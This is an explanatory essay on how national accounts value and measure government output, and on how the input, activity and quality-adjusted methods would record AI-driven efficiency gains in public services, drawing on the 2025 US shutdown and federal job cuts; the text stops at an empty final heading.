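# How national accounts measure government output, and what they would miss or distort about AI's economic effects

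## How statisticians measure what governments produce

National accounts are the statistics a country uses to add up everything its economy produces, and their best-known total is gross domestic product (GDP). Most goods and services can, in principle, simply be valued at the price buyers pay. But governments also supply many services that nobody buys at a price covering their cost, such as state schooling, policing, defence and the handling of benefit claims. Statisticians call this non-market output. It accounts for about 20% of GDP in the UK, about 14% in the US and between 19% and 24% in the rest of the G7 group of rich economies, according to the UK Statistics Authority's *The Quality Adjustment of Public Services* (2023).

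Since these services have no price, statisticians rely on conventions to decide what they are worth and whether governments produced more of them this year than last. The effects of AI are hard to measure with these conventions. A benefits office that uses AI might decide the same number of claims with fewer staff, decide more claims with the same staff, or make fewer mistakes. The office's official output figure could rise, stay flat or fall, depending on the country's method.

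### GDP, value added and deflators

Nominal GDP is the value of a country's output in a given year at that year's prices. Real GDP values the same output at the prices of a fixed base year, so it changes only when the quantity or quality of output changes. Statisticians also call real measures volume measures.

If a bakery sells 1,000 loaves at £2 one year and 1,000 at £2.10 the next, its nominal output rises 5%, from £2,000 to £2,100, but its real output does not change. Statisticians seldom know the number of loaves, so they usually divide the £2,100 by a price index for bread, called a deflator. Here the deflator is 1.05, which gives real output of £2,000. If the price rose only because the loaves were better, the deflator should stay at 1 and the extra £100 should count as real output. Statisticians can therefore use market prices to gauge quality roughly, but they cannot do this for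 free services.

Adding up all sales would count some output twice, because the price of bread includes flour that a mill has already sold. GDP therefore sums value added, which is output minus the goods and services bought in to produce it. If the bakery's output is £2,000 and it spends £800 on flour and power, its value added is £1,200. To calculate real value added, statisticians usually deflate output and purchases separately and then subtract, which they call double deflation.

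These rules come from the System of National Accounts (SNA), a manual that countries have agreed through the United Nations since 1948. Its latest editions date from 2008 and 2025. Double deflation is sound in theory, according to the draft of the 2025 edition in the UK Statistics Authority's *SNA Chapters* (2024), but value added is a small difference between two much larger numbers, so a modest error in either one can distort it.

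### Why cost stands in for price

Suppose a public office has 100 staff, each paid £40,000 a year, who decide 10,000 benefit claims a year. Claimants pay nothing, so there is no price to multiply by 10,000. Statisticians instead value the office's output at what it costs to run. Leaving aside rent and computers for now, that is £4 million, or £400 a claim.

A real government has more kinds of costs. Eurostat's *Guidance on non-market output in the context of the COVID-19 crisis* (2020) lists those counted in the EU as staff pay, purchased goods and services, depreciation (the wearing out of buildings and equipment), and certain taxes less subsidies. In the US, general government output in 2012 was $2,994 billion, made up of $1,556 billion in pay, $433 billion in depreciation and $1,005 billion in purchases, according to *Government Consumption Expenditures and Gross Investment* (2019) from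 the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the agency that compiles US GDP. The value of a business's output also includes profit, which is zero by definition for government.

This method has some odd results. During the pandemic, Eurostat told national statisticians that a government's nominal output would stay largely unchanged if it kept paying employees who were working short hours or not at all. Paying nurses a bonus would add to output, but unpaid overtime by the same nurses would not.

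Statisticians can justify valuing government output at the sum of its costs by looking at how competitive markets behave. Rival producers bid a price down towards the cost of production, including a normal margin, and buyers bid it up towards the benefit they expect. Cost, price and expected benefit end up equal, so statisticians can use cost in place of a price they cannot observe. The UK Statistics Authority's *National Statistician's Independent Review of the Measurement of Public Services Productivity* (2025) sets out this argument but also explains why cost may understate the value of public services. A government with a limited budget cannot fund everything worth funding, so if it picks the most valuable things first, the benefits of what it funds exceed the costs on average. That governments spend in order of social value is a generous assumption.

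Economists were never wholly comfortable with these conventions. Simon Kuznets, one of the founders of national accounting, proposed leaving government services out of the accounts, and John Hicks changed his position at least twice, as the UK Statistics Authority recounts.

The 2025 SNA adds a return on public capital to the sum of costs. Existing practice counts only depreciation as the cost of a public building, while a private landlord's rent would also include a return on the money invested in it. BEA notes that including a return would tend to raise the level of government output and of GDP, and a background paper from the UN Statistics Division describes the effect on GDP of the more consistent sum-of-costs method as potentially significant.

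### Three ways to measure volume

Costs determine the nominal value of government output, but not how much more or less service the public received than the year before. Statisticians have three methods for measuring that change, each of which needs more data than the last.

**Deflated inputs.** Inputs are the labour, bought goods and services, and capital that an office uses up. If the claims office gives everyone a 5% pay rise, its costs go from £4 million to £4.2 million. Statisticians divide the new cost by a pay index of 1.05 and get £4 million, so the volume of inputs has not changed. They then assume that the volume of output has not changed either, because under the inputs-equals-outputs convention a service's output grows exactly as fast as its inputs. Productivity is output divided by input, so its measured growth is always zero. If the office hires five more people, its measured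 output rises 5% even if they never decide a claim.

One possible correction is to assume some productivity growth and add it to the output figures. The SNA allows a version of this, in which statisticians build an artificial output price index, for example by using the productivity growth of a similar process elsewhere. The Eurostat handbook on prices and volumes, which the UK Statistics Authority reproduces, objects to the general idea, saying there is no reason why an adjustment of 1% should be more plausible than one of 0%, since productivity might just as well have fallen. Statisticians could check the assumption only by measuring output, which would make the assumption unnecessary. The same objection would apply to adding an "AI dividend" to the figures for government.

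**A cost-weighted activity index.** Here statisticians count what the office does. Counting alone is too crude, because some activities are much bigger than others. Suppose the office decides 8,000 simple claims at £200 each and 2,000 complicated ones at £1,200 each, which together make up the £4 million. The index multiplies each count by its unit cost in the base year:

index = (c₁ × n₁ + c₂ × n₂ + …) ÷ (c₁ × m₁ + c₂ × m₂ + …)

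In this formula, m₁ is the number of type-1 activities in the base year, n₁ is the number in the current year, and c₁ is the base-year cost of one such activity. The index uses only base-year unit costs, so inflation does not affect it. If simple claims rise by 10%, from 8,000 to 8,800, the top line becomes £4.16 million and the index is 1.04. If complicated claims rise by 10% instead, the index is 1.06. Each activity's weight is its share of base-year spending, here 40% for simple claims and 60% for complicated ones.

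The Office for National Statistics (ONS), which compiles Britain's accounts, uses this formula for schools, with the previous year as the base year. The activity is the number of pupils multiplied by the attendance rate, and the weight is the cost per pupil in each type of school. When the ONS improved these volume figures in 2025, real output changed but nominal GDP did not, because the nominal figures still came from costs. The implied deflator, which is nominal output divided by real output, therefore changed too.

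The index's weakness is that it treats a costlier activity as more output. Suppose the office starts handling 1,000 of its complicated claims by the simple route and reaches the same decisions. It now has 9,000 simple claims and 1,000 complicated ones. At base-year costs these are worth £3 million, so the index falls 25%, even though the office still decides 10,000 claims. In a similar example from the Eurostat handbook, a better treatment reduces the number of operations that patients need, so a count of operations falls. The remedy is to give equal weights to services that do the same job at different costs. ONS began to do this in parts of healthcare following the UK Statistics Authority's 2025 review.

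**Quality adjustment.** The index treats every activity within a category as identical from year to year. A quality adjustment multiplies the index by a measure of how results have changed, such as survival after surgery or exam attainment. ONS treats a 1% gain in quality as equal to 1% more output. The 2025 review justifies this with the example of a factory that makes one good brick this year and two broken ones next year. The factory has not doubled its output, because nobody will pay for a broken brick. In a market, the price would drop to zero and the accounts would record the loss. A free service has no price to reflect the change in quality, so statisticians have to make the correction themselves.

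The SNA distinguishes a service from its outcome. People may live longer because of hospitals, but also because they smoke less and eat better. When statisticians adjust output for outcomes, they should count only the part the service brought about. That part may be small in education. The UK Statistics Authority cites evidence that education services account for around 30% of attainment once family background and ability are taken into account.

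The choice of indicator is the most contested part. ONS's adjustment raised British education output by 25% between 1997 and 2019, when people were arguing about whether exam grades had become easier to get. Ministers can influence exam policy, so a measure that relies on grades is not fully independent of the government it measures. But the adjustment for public order and safety, which covers prisons and courts, has been negative since 2010 because of prison violence, reoffending and slow courts.

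ONS combines all three methods in its public service productivity statistics, which divide an index of public service output by an index of all inputs. Total factor productivity (TFP), the usual measure for the private economy, instead compares output with labour and capital combined. ONS warns against comparing its public service figures directly with its other productivity measures, because it does not subtract purchases from public service output.

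### Which method the experts and the rules prefer

The economist Erwin Diewert, in *Productivity Measurement in the Public Sector* (2017), bases the choice of method on the available data. If there is little or no information on the quantity of a service, statisticians have to set output growth equal to input growth. If they can count the service, they lack only a price for each unit, and Diewert offers two substitutes: the unit cost of producing it, or the value that purchasers put on it. Diewert (2010) has the same structure, with inputs as the last resort. Purchasers' valuations are closer to a market price, but in the claims office that would mean knowing what a correct decision is worth to a claimant. Unit costs are already in the office's accounts, which largely explains why statisticians normally use cost weights.

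Britain ran into problems with counting output early on. The 1993 SNA recommended that countries measure public services directly, and from about 1998 ONS did so for roughly two-thirds of them by value. The measured productivity of those services fell by more than 20% in the four or five years after 1997. Nobody could find other evidence of a collapse on that scale, and users began to doubt the GDP figures that included the new estimates. At the end of 2003 the head of Britain's statistical service, Len Cook, asked the economist Sir Tony Atkinson to review the methods.

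The Atkinson Review, published in January 2005, backed direct measurement and blamed the strange results on how ONS had carried it out. The review argued that GDP should measure value, which a count of activities can miss. For instance, if output is measured by counting fires put out, a fire service looks less productive when it gets better at preventing them. The review therefore called for output to include a quality adjustment for the service's extra contribution to the result. Twenty years later, the first recommendation of the UK Statistics Authority's review was that ONS keep Atkinson's principles.

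Atkinson's approach also helped to shape the 2008 SNA, which distinguishes individual services from collective ones. Individual services, such as health care and schooling, go to identifiable people, and the SNA recommends measuring them by counting output and adjusting for quality. Collective services, such as defence and policymaking, go to everyone at once, and much of their work is prevention, which is hard to count. Statisticians may measure these services by their inputs, provided that they include all inputs, not only labour, and tell users which method they used.

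The 2025 edition, which the UN's Economic and Social Council adopted without a vote in June 2025, keeps this scheme. The October 2024 draft had the same three methods and the same preference for counting individual services as the 2008 edition. One change since then may matter in practice. Under the 2008 text, countries were to test new output measures "for a substantial period of time" and use the input method until the tests proved satisfactory, which gave cautious statistical offices a good reason to wait. The UN Statistics Division's *Report on the Outcome of the Global Consultation* proposes replacing that paragraph with a simpler one that asks for expert testing and a full assessment of the effects, in line with other revisions.

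### What the US, the EU and the UK do

The US measures almost all general government output by its inputs. BEA says that its real estimates generally follow real inputs and so assume no change in productivity. It would prefer to count services where it can, and lists students educated, patients treated and fires extinguished as candidates. It notes that the British caseload measures have drawn criticism, and calls its own research on alternatives preliminary.

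EU countries follow the European System of Accounts (ESA 2010), which has the force of law. It requires them to count output in education, and in health wherever they can define reasonably uniform products. They may use input methods for other individual services, and most countries use them for collective services. The SNA recommends adjusting output measures for quality, but the EU rules forbid this in the main accounts and allow adjusted figures only in supplementary tables. Eurostat grades methods from A (the best) to C, and it gives a quality-adjusted output measure for schools a C, the same grade as measuring inputs instead of counting pupils.

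The EU's reasons have some merit. To measure results, someone has to decide what a service is for, and ESA 2010 gives the example of choosing between a treatment that gives a patient one more year in good health and one that gives two more in bad health. Countries would choose differently, and their GDP figures would stop being comparable. The EU wants comparable figures because each member's budget contribution depends on its national income, but this is a weaker reason, since contributions use national income in current prices and a quality adjustment changes only the volume figures. ONS officials, citing 2019 work by Foxton and colleagues, add that a shared method does not make results comparable if it leaves out what differs between countries. A method that ignores quality understates output in a country whose hospitals are improving and overstates it in one whose hospitals are getting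 worse.

The UK falls between the two systems. ONS measures about two-thirds of public service output directly in its productivity statistics and sets the rest equal to inputs. It measures defence, immigration and a mixed group of other services entirely by inputs. It directly measures 52% of police output, 71% of children's social care and 37% of adult social care. It also measures most health output directly, but uses inputs for the roughly 12% that the government buys from providers outside the National Health Service.

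Quality adjustments are not part of GDP in the UK or under the EU rules, ESA 2010. The UK uses them only in its separate productivity statistics, where they covered 55% of public services by volume by the time of the UK Statistics Authority's 2025 review. The UK kept to ESA 2010 after leaving the EU, partly because of its withdrawal agreements and partly to avoid changing its methods twice. In July 2023 the National Statistician agreed to bring the adjustments into GDP. As of May 2025, when the review was last updated, the Authority expected this to happen together with the other changes for the 2025 SNA, perhaps in phases and subject to funding. An ONS improvement plan puts the extra investment for the move to the new SNA in "later years". Heys (2025), in *New Measures of Public Service Productivity*, urges other countries to adopt quality adjustments as they take up the new edition.

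These differences have already affected comparisons between countries. During the pandemic, the UK recorded a larger fall in GDP than countries that assumed output equal to inputs, partly because it counted what most of its public services produced.

### One claims office, measured three ways

Suppose the claims office gets an AI system that reads applications and drafts decisions. In case A, 80 staff decide the same 10,000 claims and the office cuts the other 20 posts. In case B, all 100 staff stay and decide 12,500 claims. In case C, 100 staff decide 10,000 claims, but their error rate falls from 10% to 5%. Pay does not change, and we assume for now that the AI is free.

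| | Spending | Output by inputs | Output by activity | Activity with quality adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: same claims, 80 staff | −20% | −20% | 0 | 0 |
| B: 12,500 claims, 100 staff | 0 | 0 | +25% | +25% |
| C: errors fall from 10% to 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | +5.6% |

An American office would appear in the inputs column. An EU office could appear in that column or the next, since the rules allow either for this kind of work. In Britain, the activity column is the one whose figures can enter GDP, and those in the last column appear only in the productivity statistics.

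In case A, spending falls to £3.2 million, and nominal output falls with it under every method. The methods differ in how they split that fall between price and quantity. Under the input method, the price of the service is unchanged and the quantity falls by a fifth. Under the activity method, the office still processes 10,000 claims, valued at the base-year cost of £400 each, so real output stays at £4 million and the price falls by a fifth, to £320 a claim. Productivity therefore rises by 25% (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25). The input method also misses what the economy gains when the 20 people find other work. If private firms hire them and they add £800,000 of output, real GDP rises by £800,000 under the activity method. Under the input method, real GDP does not change, because the fall in the office's measured output cancels the private gain.

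If the office pays £400,000 a year for the AI, its inputs total £3.6 million. Output then falls by 10% under the input method. Under the activity method, output is still £4 million, and productivity rises by 11% (4 divided by 3.6), compared with 25% when the AI was free. The office's own value added falls by 20% under the input method and by 10% under the activity method, because an outside supplier now does part of the work. If that supplier is in the same country, its value added also counts towards GDP. All of these figures would change with the deflator that statisticians chose for the £400,000.

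In Case B, inputs are unchanged, so the input method shows no growth. But valued at £400 a claim, the 12,500 decisions come to £5 million, 25% more than before.

Case C is the kind of gain that is easiest to miss. Staff, spending and claims are unchanged, but 9,500 people get the right decision instead of 9,000. That is a rise of 5.6% if a wrong decision is worth nothing. If a wrong decision is worth half as much as a right one, perhaps because many claimants still get most of their money, the gain is 2.6%. If it does as much harm as a right one does good, the gain is 12.5%. All three calculations use the same error records, so the statistician has to choose which figure to publish.

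## The 2025 US shutdown and federal job cuts: output measured by hours worked

In the autumn of 2025 the US federal government sent hundreds of thousands of its staff home for six weeks and later paid them for the time. Pay and work usually rise and fall together, so it seldom matters which one statisticians track. During the shutdown they did not, so BEA, which measures almost all US government output by its inputs, had to decide how to record staff who were paid the same for less work. The permanent job cuts of the same year posed a similar problem. Together the two episodes give a fair idea of what American statistics would show if AI took over some of the government's work.

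### Six weeks of pay without work

Funding for federal agencies lapsed on 1 October 2025 and returned on 12 November. In such a shutdown, agencies furlough (send home) staff whose work can wait and keep the rest working without pay, often because their jobs protect life or property. Agencies furloughed at least 670,000 people and kept about 730,000 working unpaid, according to a Bipartisan Policy Center estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *The 2025 (FY2026) Government Shutdown* (2026). The law that ended the shutdown gave both groups full back pay.

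Nominal pay therefore did not change, because BEA records pay when staff earn it rather than when they receive it. Real pay, which BEA calls real compensation, measures labour input, such as hours worked. BEA normally estimates it from Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) employment figures. But BLS counts furloughed workers as employed if they eventually get back pay, so its figures would have shown no loss of work. BEA therefore lowers real compensation itself, using the number of furloughed workers and the days they missed. It then divides nominal by real compensation to get the price of federal labour, which rises while furloughed workers are paid for days they do not work.

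If an employee who earns $2,000 a week is furloughed for six weeks of a 13-week quarter, nominal compensation stays at $26,000, but real compensation falls to $14,000, the pay for seven weeks. The implied price is 26,000 ÷ 14,000, or 1.86, so in the accounts the government paid 86% more for each hour the employee worked.

BEA treated the shutdown of December 2018 to January 2019 in the same way. Agencies without funding furloughed roughly 340,000 of their about 800,000 staff. BEA counted the full output of everyone who worked, although the government paid them late. BEA can make this adjustment from a count of people and days, without knowing how many tax returns or benefit claims anyone processed.

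BEA estimated that the missing hours took about 1.0 percentage point off real GDP growth in the fourth quarter of 2025. US growth rates are annualised, meaning they show how much GDP would grow in a year at the quarter's pace, so the loss in the quarter itself was about 0.25% of GDP. BEA's estimate for the shorter shutdown of October 2013 was 0.3 percentage points.

These estimates cover only federal employees. The accounts place federal contractors in private industry, and BEA cannot separate their lost work from everything else that changed in the quarter. Contractors are a large group. *The Impact on the Labor Market of Potential Reductions in Federal Employment* (Pitts, 2025) uses an estimate that over 8 million people either work for the federal government or depend on its contracts and grants for their jobs.

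The adjustment also pushed up measured inflation. Nominal federal pay held steady while real pay fell, so the point lost from real growth showed up as higher prices. BEA's price index for everything that American households, firms and governments bought rose at an annual rate of 3.7% in the quarter, against 2.9% for consumer prices alone. The higher measured price of a federal hour worked probably explains most of that gap.

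### What happened to growth in the quarter

BEA lowered its estimate of growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 from 1.4% in February 2026 to 0.7% in March and 0.5% in April, according to its *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026). Its annual revision in September covered every quarter back to the start of 2021, and the figure is now 0.2%, according to the BEA data in Brown (2026), *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*.

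The shutdown estimate did not cause these changes, since BEA kept it at about 1.0 percentage point in all three early releases. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate), 4th Quarter and Year 2025* (2026) attributes the March downward revision to weaker exports, consumer spending, investment and state and local construction. The April downward revision came mainly from business inventories. If the shutdown estimate still holds, the economy would have grown at about 1.2% with federal staff at work.

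In BEA's first estimate, *GDP (Advance Estimate), 4th Quarter and Year 2025* (2026), the fall in government spending was entirely federal, and pay for both defence and civilian staff declined. Real value added in government as a whole fell at an annual rate of 7.8%, or about 2% in the quarter, even though this includes state and local governments, which did not shut down. Washington, DC, where the federal government is the main employer, had the steepest fall in real GDP in the country, at an annual rate of 8.3%.

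The Congressional Research Service describes the lost production as mostly unrecoverable because nobody can make up lost working hours. The Congressional Budget Office had forecast a permanent loss of $11 billion in real GDP. Measuring output by hours makes a permanent loss almost automatic. A claims office that clears its backlog after reopening has only delayed its decisions. A count of those decisions would dip and then rise above normal as the office caught up, whereas BEA's figures would dip and then return to normal.

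The return to normal still lifted the next quarter's growth rate. Federal Reserve officials expected the shutdown to add about a percentage point to growth in the first quarter of 2026, after taking a point off the quarter before. BEA's September 2026 release puts first-quarter growth at 2.5%, some of which came from federal employees returning to work.

### Resignations, paid leave and a 9% fall

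The Trump administration began cutting the federal workforce in early 2025. It dismissed some employees, encouraged others to retire early or take a buyout, and offered a Deferred Resignation Program, under which staff agreed to leave later in the year and most went on paid leave until then.

BEA published a separate note on how it records these departures. Someone who retires, takes a buyout or loses their job drops out of the BLS employment figures, which lowers real compensation with no special adjustment, but someone on paid leave stays in those figures. BEA estimated that about 75,000 people accepted deferred resignation in the first quarter of 2025 and that their agencies required about 15% of them to keep working. It adjusted real compensation down for the other 64,000 or so for the part of the quarter when they were not working, and did the same for some dismissed staff who were reinstated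 but placed on leave. As in a shutdown, nominal pay did not change, so the implied price of federal labour rose for a time.

A federal employee who took the offer therefore counted in both spending and output while at work, in spending only while on leave, and in neither after the resignation took effect. Many of these resignations took effect in October 2025, when federal employment fell by 162,000 or 179,000 (the Congressional Research Service gives both figures), mostly because of deferred resignations. The drop happened during the shutdown but had little to do with it. If BEA was still adjusting for these people's leave, their departure should have lowered federal spending in October and left real output unchanged.

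The cuts are easiest to see in the real compensation of civilian federal staff, which BEA labels nondefense. In 2017 dollars at an annual rate, it fell from $208.4 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to $205.1 billion in the first quarter of 2025, $194.2 billion in the second and $189.8 billion in the third. The total fall was 8.9% in nine months, more than half of it in the second quarter. The figures come from *Real federal government consumption expenditures* on FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. They date from December 2025, so BEA's later revision may have changed them slightly.

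Under the inputs-equals-outputs convention, an 8.9% fall in real compensation counts as an 8.9% fall in what these employees produced. The GDP figures would be the same whether the true loss was smaller, because many of them did work that nobody needed, or larger, because agencies lost specialists others relied on.

The fall comes to $18.6 billion a year in 2017 prices, less than 0.1% of GDP. Real value added in government as a whole rose by less than 0.1% in 2025, so growth elsewhere in government must have made up for the civilian federal cuts.

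### The same cuts with AI doing the work

Suppose agencies had cut these jobs because AI could do the work equally well. GDP before the change is 1. Government staff produce a share g of it, valued at their pay, and everyone else produces 1 − g. AI replaces a fraction λ of the staff with no loss of service. For the moment, the AI is assumed to cost nothing.

The true output of government is still g, because the public gets the same service. BEA would record (1 − λ)g, because it measures the staff who remain. The effect on GDP as a whole then depends on what the displaced staff do next.

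If they all find market jobs at the same pay, private output rises by λg. Recorded GDP is (1 − g + λg) + (g − λg) = 1, so it does not change. True output is (1 − g + λg) + g = 1 + λg. Recorded GDP therefore omits the whole gain, as it did with the claims office's 20 former staff.

If the former staff all stay jobless, private output does not change. Recorded GDP falls to 1 − λg, while true output is still 1. The public has lost no output, although the former staff have lost their incomes.

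In practice only some would find work. If half of them did, true output would rise by half of λg and recorded GDP would fall by half of λg. The gap between the two is λg in every case, because the error lies entirely in the measurement of the government's own output. The share who find work determines only how much of the gap is a real gain that GDP misses and how much is a recorded loss that did not happen.

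Spending on AI narrows the gap because it counts as an input. If the government spends a fraction k of the saved pay on AI, recorded government output falls by only (1 − k)λg. In the claims office described earlier, the AI cost half of what the office saved on staff, so the gap would halve.

Marketplace's *Federal workers’ salaries represent less than 5% of federal spending* (2025) puts US federal workers' salaries at about 1% of GDP. If AI replaced 9% of these workers, roughly the size of the 2025 cut, the gap between measured and actual output would be 0.09% of GDP, too small to notice among ordinary revisions. If it replaced 30%, the gap would be 0.3%.

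State and local governments employ most US government workers, including teachers and police officers, and BEA measures their output by inputs too. Government non-market output is about 14% of US GDP, and pay made up 52% of government output in 2012. If that proportion still holds, government pay (g) is about 7% of GDP. Replacing 9% of all government staff would then open a gap of about 0.6% of GDP. Replacing 30% would open a gap of about 2.1%, or about 0.2 percentage points of growth a year over ten years.

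If AI took over the work of a quarter of federal staff and none of them found other jobs, recorded real GDP would fall by about 0.25%, roughly as much as the shutdown reduced it in the fourth quarter of 2025. The public went without services for six weeks during the shutdown, but would lose none in the AI case. The two falls in GDP could be distinguished only by the price and spending figures. In the shutdown, federal spending on pay held steady and the price of labour jumped, whereas with AI, spending on pay would fall and the price would stay the same.

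The recorded result would also depend on what an agency did with staff it no longer needed. Suppose AI decides all of an office's claims, and claimants get the same decisions whatever happens to the staff. If the agency dismisses them, measured output and spending both fall. If it puts them on paid leave, BEA's practice in 2025 suggests that measured output would fall and the price of labour would rise. If it keeps them at work with nothing to do, measured output and spending stay the same.

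### The proposal to take government out of GDP

Around the start of March 2025, as the job cuts were getting under way, two members of the Trump administration objected to how GDP counts government spending. Elon Musk, then leading the administration's cost-cutting drive, wrote that "a more accurate measure of GDP would exclude government spending". Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, whose department includes BEA, said on television that he would separate government spending from GDP. He argued that buying a tank was GDP, but "paying 1,000 people to think about buying a tank is not ...".

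Musk gave the example that if everyone who builds cars moved to the DMV, the state offices that issue driving licences, the country would have no cars and be much poorer, yet GDP would appear the same. This is correct if government output is measured by its inputs and the workers earn the same pay in both jobs. As in the calculation above, where workers left government for the market, GDP stays the same whatever the public gains or loses.

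Economists and commentators mostly accepted that the measure has this flaw but rejected the remedy. Axios' *Why government spending counts in GDP* pointed out that roads and schooling are real products, so a measure of the country's output would be incomplete without them. It conceded that a government could raise GDP by hiring people to do nothing. But GDP also includes private spending regardless of its merit, such as a $2,000 bottle of wine or a terrible film that cost $100 million to make.

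An economist at the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours smaller government, agreed that Washington wastes money but opposed removing government spending from GDP, because anyone can already subtract it using published figures and leaving it out would make waste harder to trace. The economist also argued that wasteful public spending does affect GDP, because it crowds out private consumption and investment and can leave the total lower. That may be true in general, but in Musk's example the added output of licence clerks exactly offsets the lost car output, so the waste would be visible only in the make-up of GDP.

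The proposal is easier to judge with the λg arithmetic. The table shows the change in true output, in GDP as BEA measures it, and in GDP without government, each as a share of the original GDP.

| What happens to a fraction λ of government jobs | True output | GDP | GDP without government |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does the work, staff find market jobs | +λg | 0 | +λg |
| AI does the work, staff stay jobless | 0 | −λg | 0 |
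| Nobody does the work, staff find market jobs | 0 | 0 | +λg |
| Nobody does the work, staff stay jobless | −λg | −λg | 0 |
| No jobs go, and AI adds a fraction λ to the work done | +λg | 0 | 0 |

Excluding government from GDP treats every job cut as if it left public services unchanged, which is correct when AI fully replaces the staff. BEA's input method treats every cut as a loss of services worth exactly the pay saved, which is correct when the service disappears with the staff. If a cut partly damages a service, the correct figure is between the two. Neither measure counts the gain when AI helps existing staff do more.

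Leaving government out of GDP would also make the figure depend on who pays for a service. If a town closed its public school and parents paid a private school to teach the same children the same lessons, GDP without government would rise.

BEA already publishes several measures that exclude government or show it separately. The best known is real final sales to private domestic purchasers, the sum of consumer spending and private fixed investment. In BEA's April estimate, it grew 1.8% in the shutdown quarter, while GDP grew 0.5%. The economist Menzie Chinn uses it as "core GDP", for example in Chinn (2026), *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*. Because it measures demand, it includes imported goods and excludes exports. An American company buying foreign-made servers raises it even if nobody in America produced anything.

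For production, BEA reports the real value added of private industries and of government side by side. In the second quarter of 2026, private services grew at an annual rate of 2.5%, private goods production at 2.3% and government at less than 0.1%. Another series covers the value added of nonfarm businesses, which was about $23.5 trillion in 2025 according to FRED's *Gross value added*. These measures already existed when Lutnick made his request, and they are closer to what he asked for than final sales are.

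Headline GDP growth still includes government spending. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports growth of 4.3%, with government spending among the contributors, alongside a 5.8% rise in private final sales. By then the political argument had shifted to whether the figures were genuine. Gore's (2026) *Trump Offers No Evidence to Support His Claims of 'Fake' GDP Figures* reports that President Trump called BEA's earlier estimate of 3.4% "fake" without offering evidence.

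BEA's plans for 2026 did not change how it measures government output. The main changes in method listed in its *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026) concern consumer spending on software, legal services and investment advice. BEA used to estimate the quantity of investment advice by dividing spending by a price index. It now uses BLS's survey of jobs, hours and pay in the industry, a method closer to the one the accounts use for government. If advisers use AI to serve the same clients with fewer staff, the measured volume of their advice will tend to fall.

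## A free chatbot in a public clinic: can better technology lower measured productivity?

If AI helps an American agency's existing staff do more work, the agency's measured output and productivity stay the same. The economists Kuosmanen and Zhou (2025) argue in *Paradoxes of the public sector productivity measurement* that better technology can even make the measured productivity of a public service fall. In one of their examples, a clinic adopts a free AI chatbot to screen patients' inquiries, and its staff handle more cases a day with no extra people or equipment. If they are right, a government that relied on productivity figures could mistake a successful AI project for a failure.

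### Cost divided by capacity

Economists often write output as Y = A × f(K, L), where K is capital, L is labour, and f, the production function, gives the amount that a given mix of the two can produce. A is total factor productivity (TFP), which equals Y ÷ f(K, L).

The clinic's patients pay nothing, so Kuosmanen and Zhou replace Y with the clinic's costs, rK + wL, where r and w are the prices of capital and labour after general inflation. This gives

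measured TFP = (rK + wL) ÷ f(K, L)

Better technology raises f, because the same staff and equipment can do more. The staff, the equipment and their prices have not changed, so the numerator stays the same and the ratio falls. Suppose the clinic costs 100 a day to run and can see 100 patients a day, which gives a ratio of 1.0. If the chatbot raises capacity to 125 patients at the same cost, the ratio drops to 0.8. Measured productivity falls by 20%, although the clinic's actual productivity has risen by 25%.

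The same formula produces three more paradoxes:

- The clinic moves paperwork from doctors to lower-paid assistants and sees the same 100 patients at a cost of 90. The ratio falls to 0.9.
- The clinic doubles its staff and equipment and, because larger clinics run more smoothly, can see 250 patients instead of 200. The ratio is 200 ÷ 250, or 0.8.
- The clinic negotiates cheaper supplies or pays lower wages, and its costs fall to 95. The ratio falls to 0.95, although the clinic's work has not changed.

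Kuosmanen and Zhou suggest reading such figures with "reverse psychology", since a fall may be a sign of improvement. A fifth paradox arises in services with regulated prices, such as buses, when analysts measure output by revenue. If a regulator cuts fares by 10% and the same passengers ride the same buses, revenue falls by 10% and so does measured productivity.

The clinic's ratio divides its cost by the number of patients it can see, which gives the cost per patient. Better technology lowers this ratio, as expected, and the result seems paradoxical only because the ratio is called productivity.

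The definition would be a problem even if the clinic's output were measured perfectly. In the growth accounting that Robert Solow introduced in 1957, better technology raises A while f stays fixed. Kuosmanen and Zhou instead put better technology into f, so a clinic that sees 125 patients and has a capacity of 125 scores 1.0, the same as before it had the chatbot.

### Why the published figure would be zero

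To arrive at 0.8, an analyst has to know that the clinic's capacity has risen to 125. Analysts measure the clinic by its costs because nobody has this kind of information. An analyst who had it could measure output directly.

In practice, analysts usually calculate the growth of TFP without estimating f at all:

TFP growth = output growth − (labour's share of value added × labour growth) − (capital's share × capital growth)

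Under the inputs-equals-outputs convention, output growth is measured as the weighted growth of labour and capital. TFP growth is output growth minus that same weighted growth, so it is zero. The chatbot changes none of these terms. Diewert gives this result for services whose output nobody counts. Kuosmanen and Zhou reach a different result because, for analytical convenience, they compare levels of TFP instead of growth rates.

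| Change at the clinic | True productivity | Cost ÷ capacity | Growth accounting, output = inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free chatbot raises capacity from 100 to 125 | +25% | −20% | 0 |
| Cheaper mix of staff cuts cost from 100 to 90 | +11% | −10% | 0 |
| Inputs double, capacity rises from 100 to 250 | +25% | −20% | 0 |
| Pay and other input prices fall 5% | 0 | −5% | 0 |

Under the input method, then, the chatbot's 25% gain would disappear from the figures, but it would not turn into a loss.

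Measured productivity can still fall under a few conditions, and one is the use of a general deflator. The zero in the last row assumes that statisticians divide the clinic's costs by an index of its own pay and prices. If they use a general price index instead, a 5% pay cut looks like a 5% drop in output. Hours worked have not changed, so measured productivity falls. This could happen in practice. The UK Statistics Authority's 2025 review notes that statisticians generally use the GDP deflator when they have no more specific one. Kuosmanen and Zhou warn that a public body could raise its measured productivity by raising wages, which is true with a general deflator but not with a pay index. The bus paradox has the same cause, since dividing revenue by an index of bus fares would leave output unchanged.

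Measured productivity could also fall if the benchmark comes from elsewhere. Suppose a researcher uses private clinics, which charge for consultations, to estimate how many patients a given staff can see, and applies the estimate to public clinics. If all the clinics adopt the chatbot, the estimate rises to 125, but the public clinic's output, measured at cost, is still 100. The researcher would wrongly report that public clinics had fallen behind.

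### The falling figures for Britain and Finland

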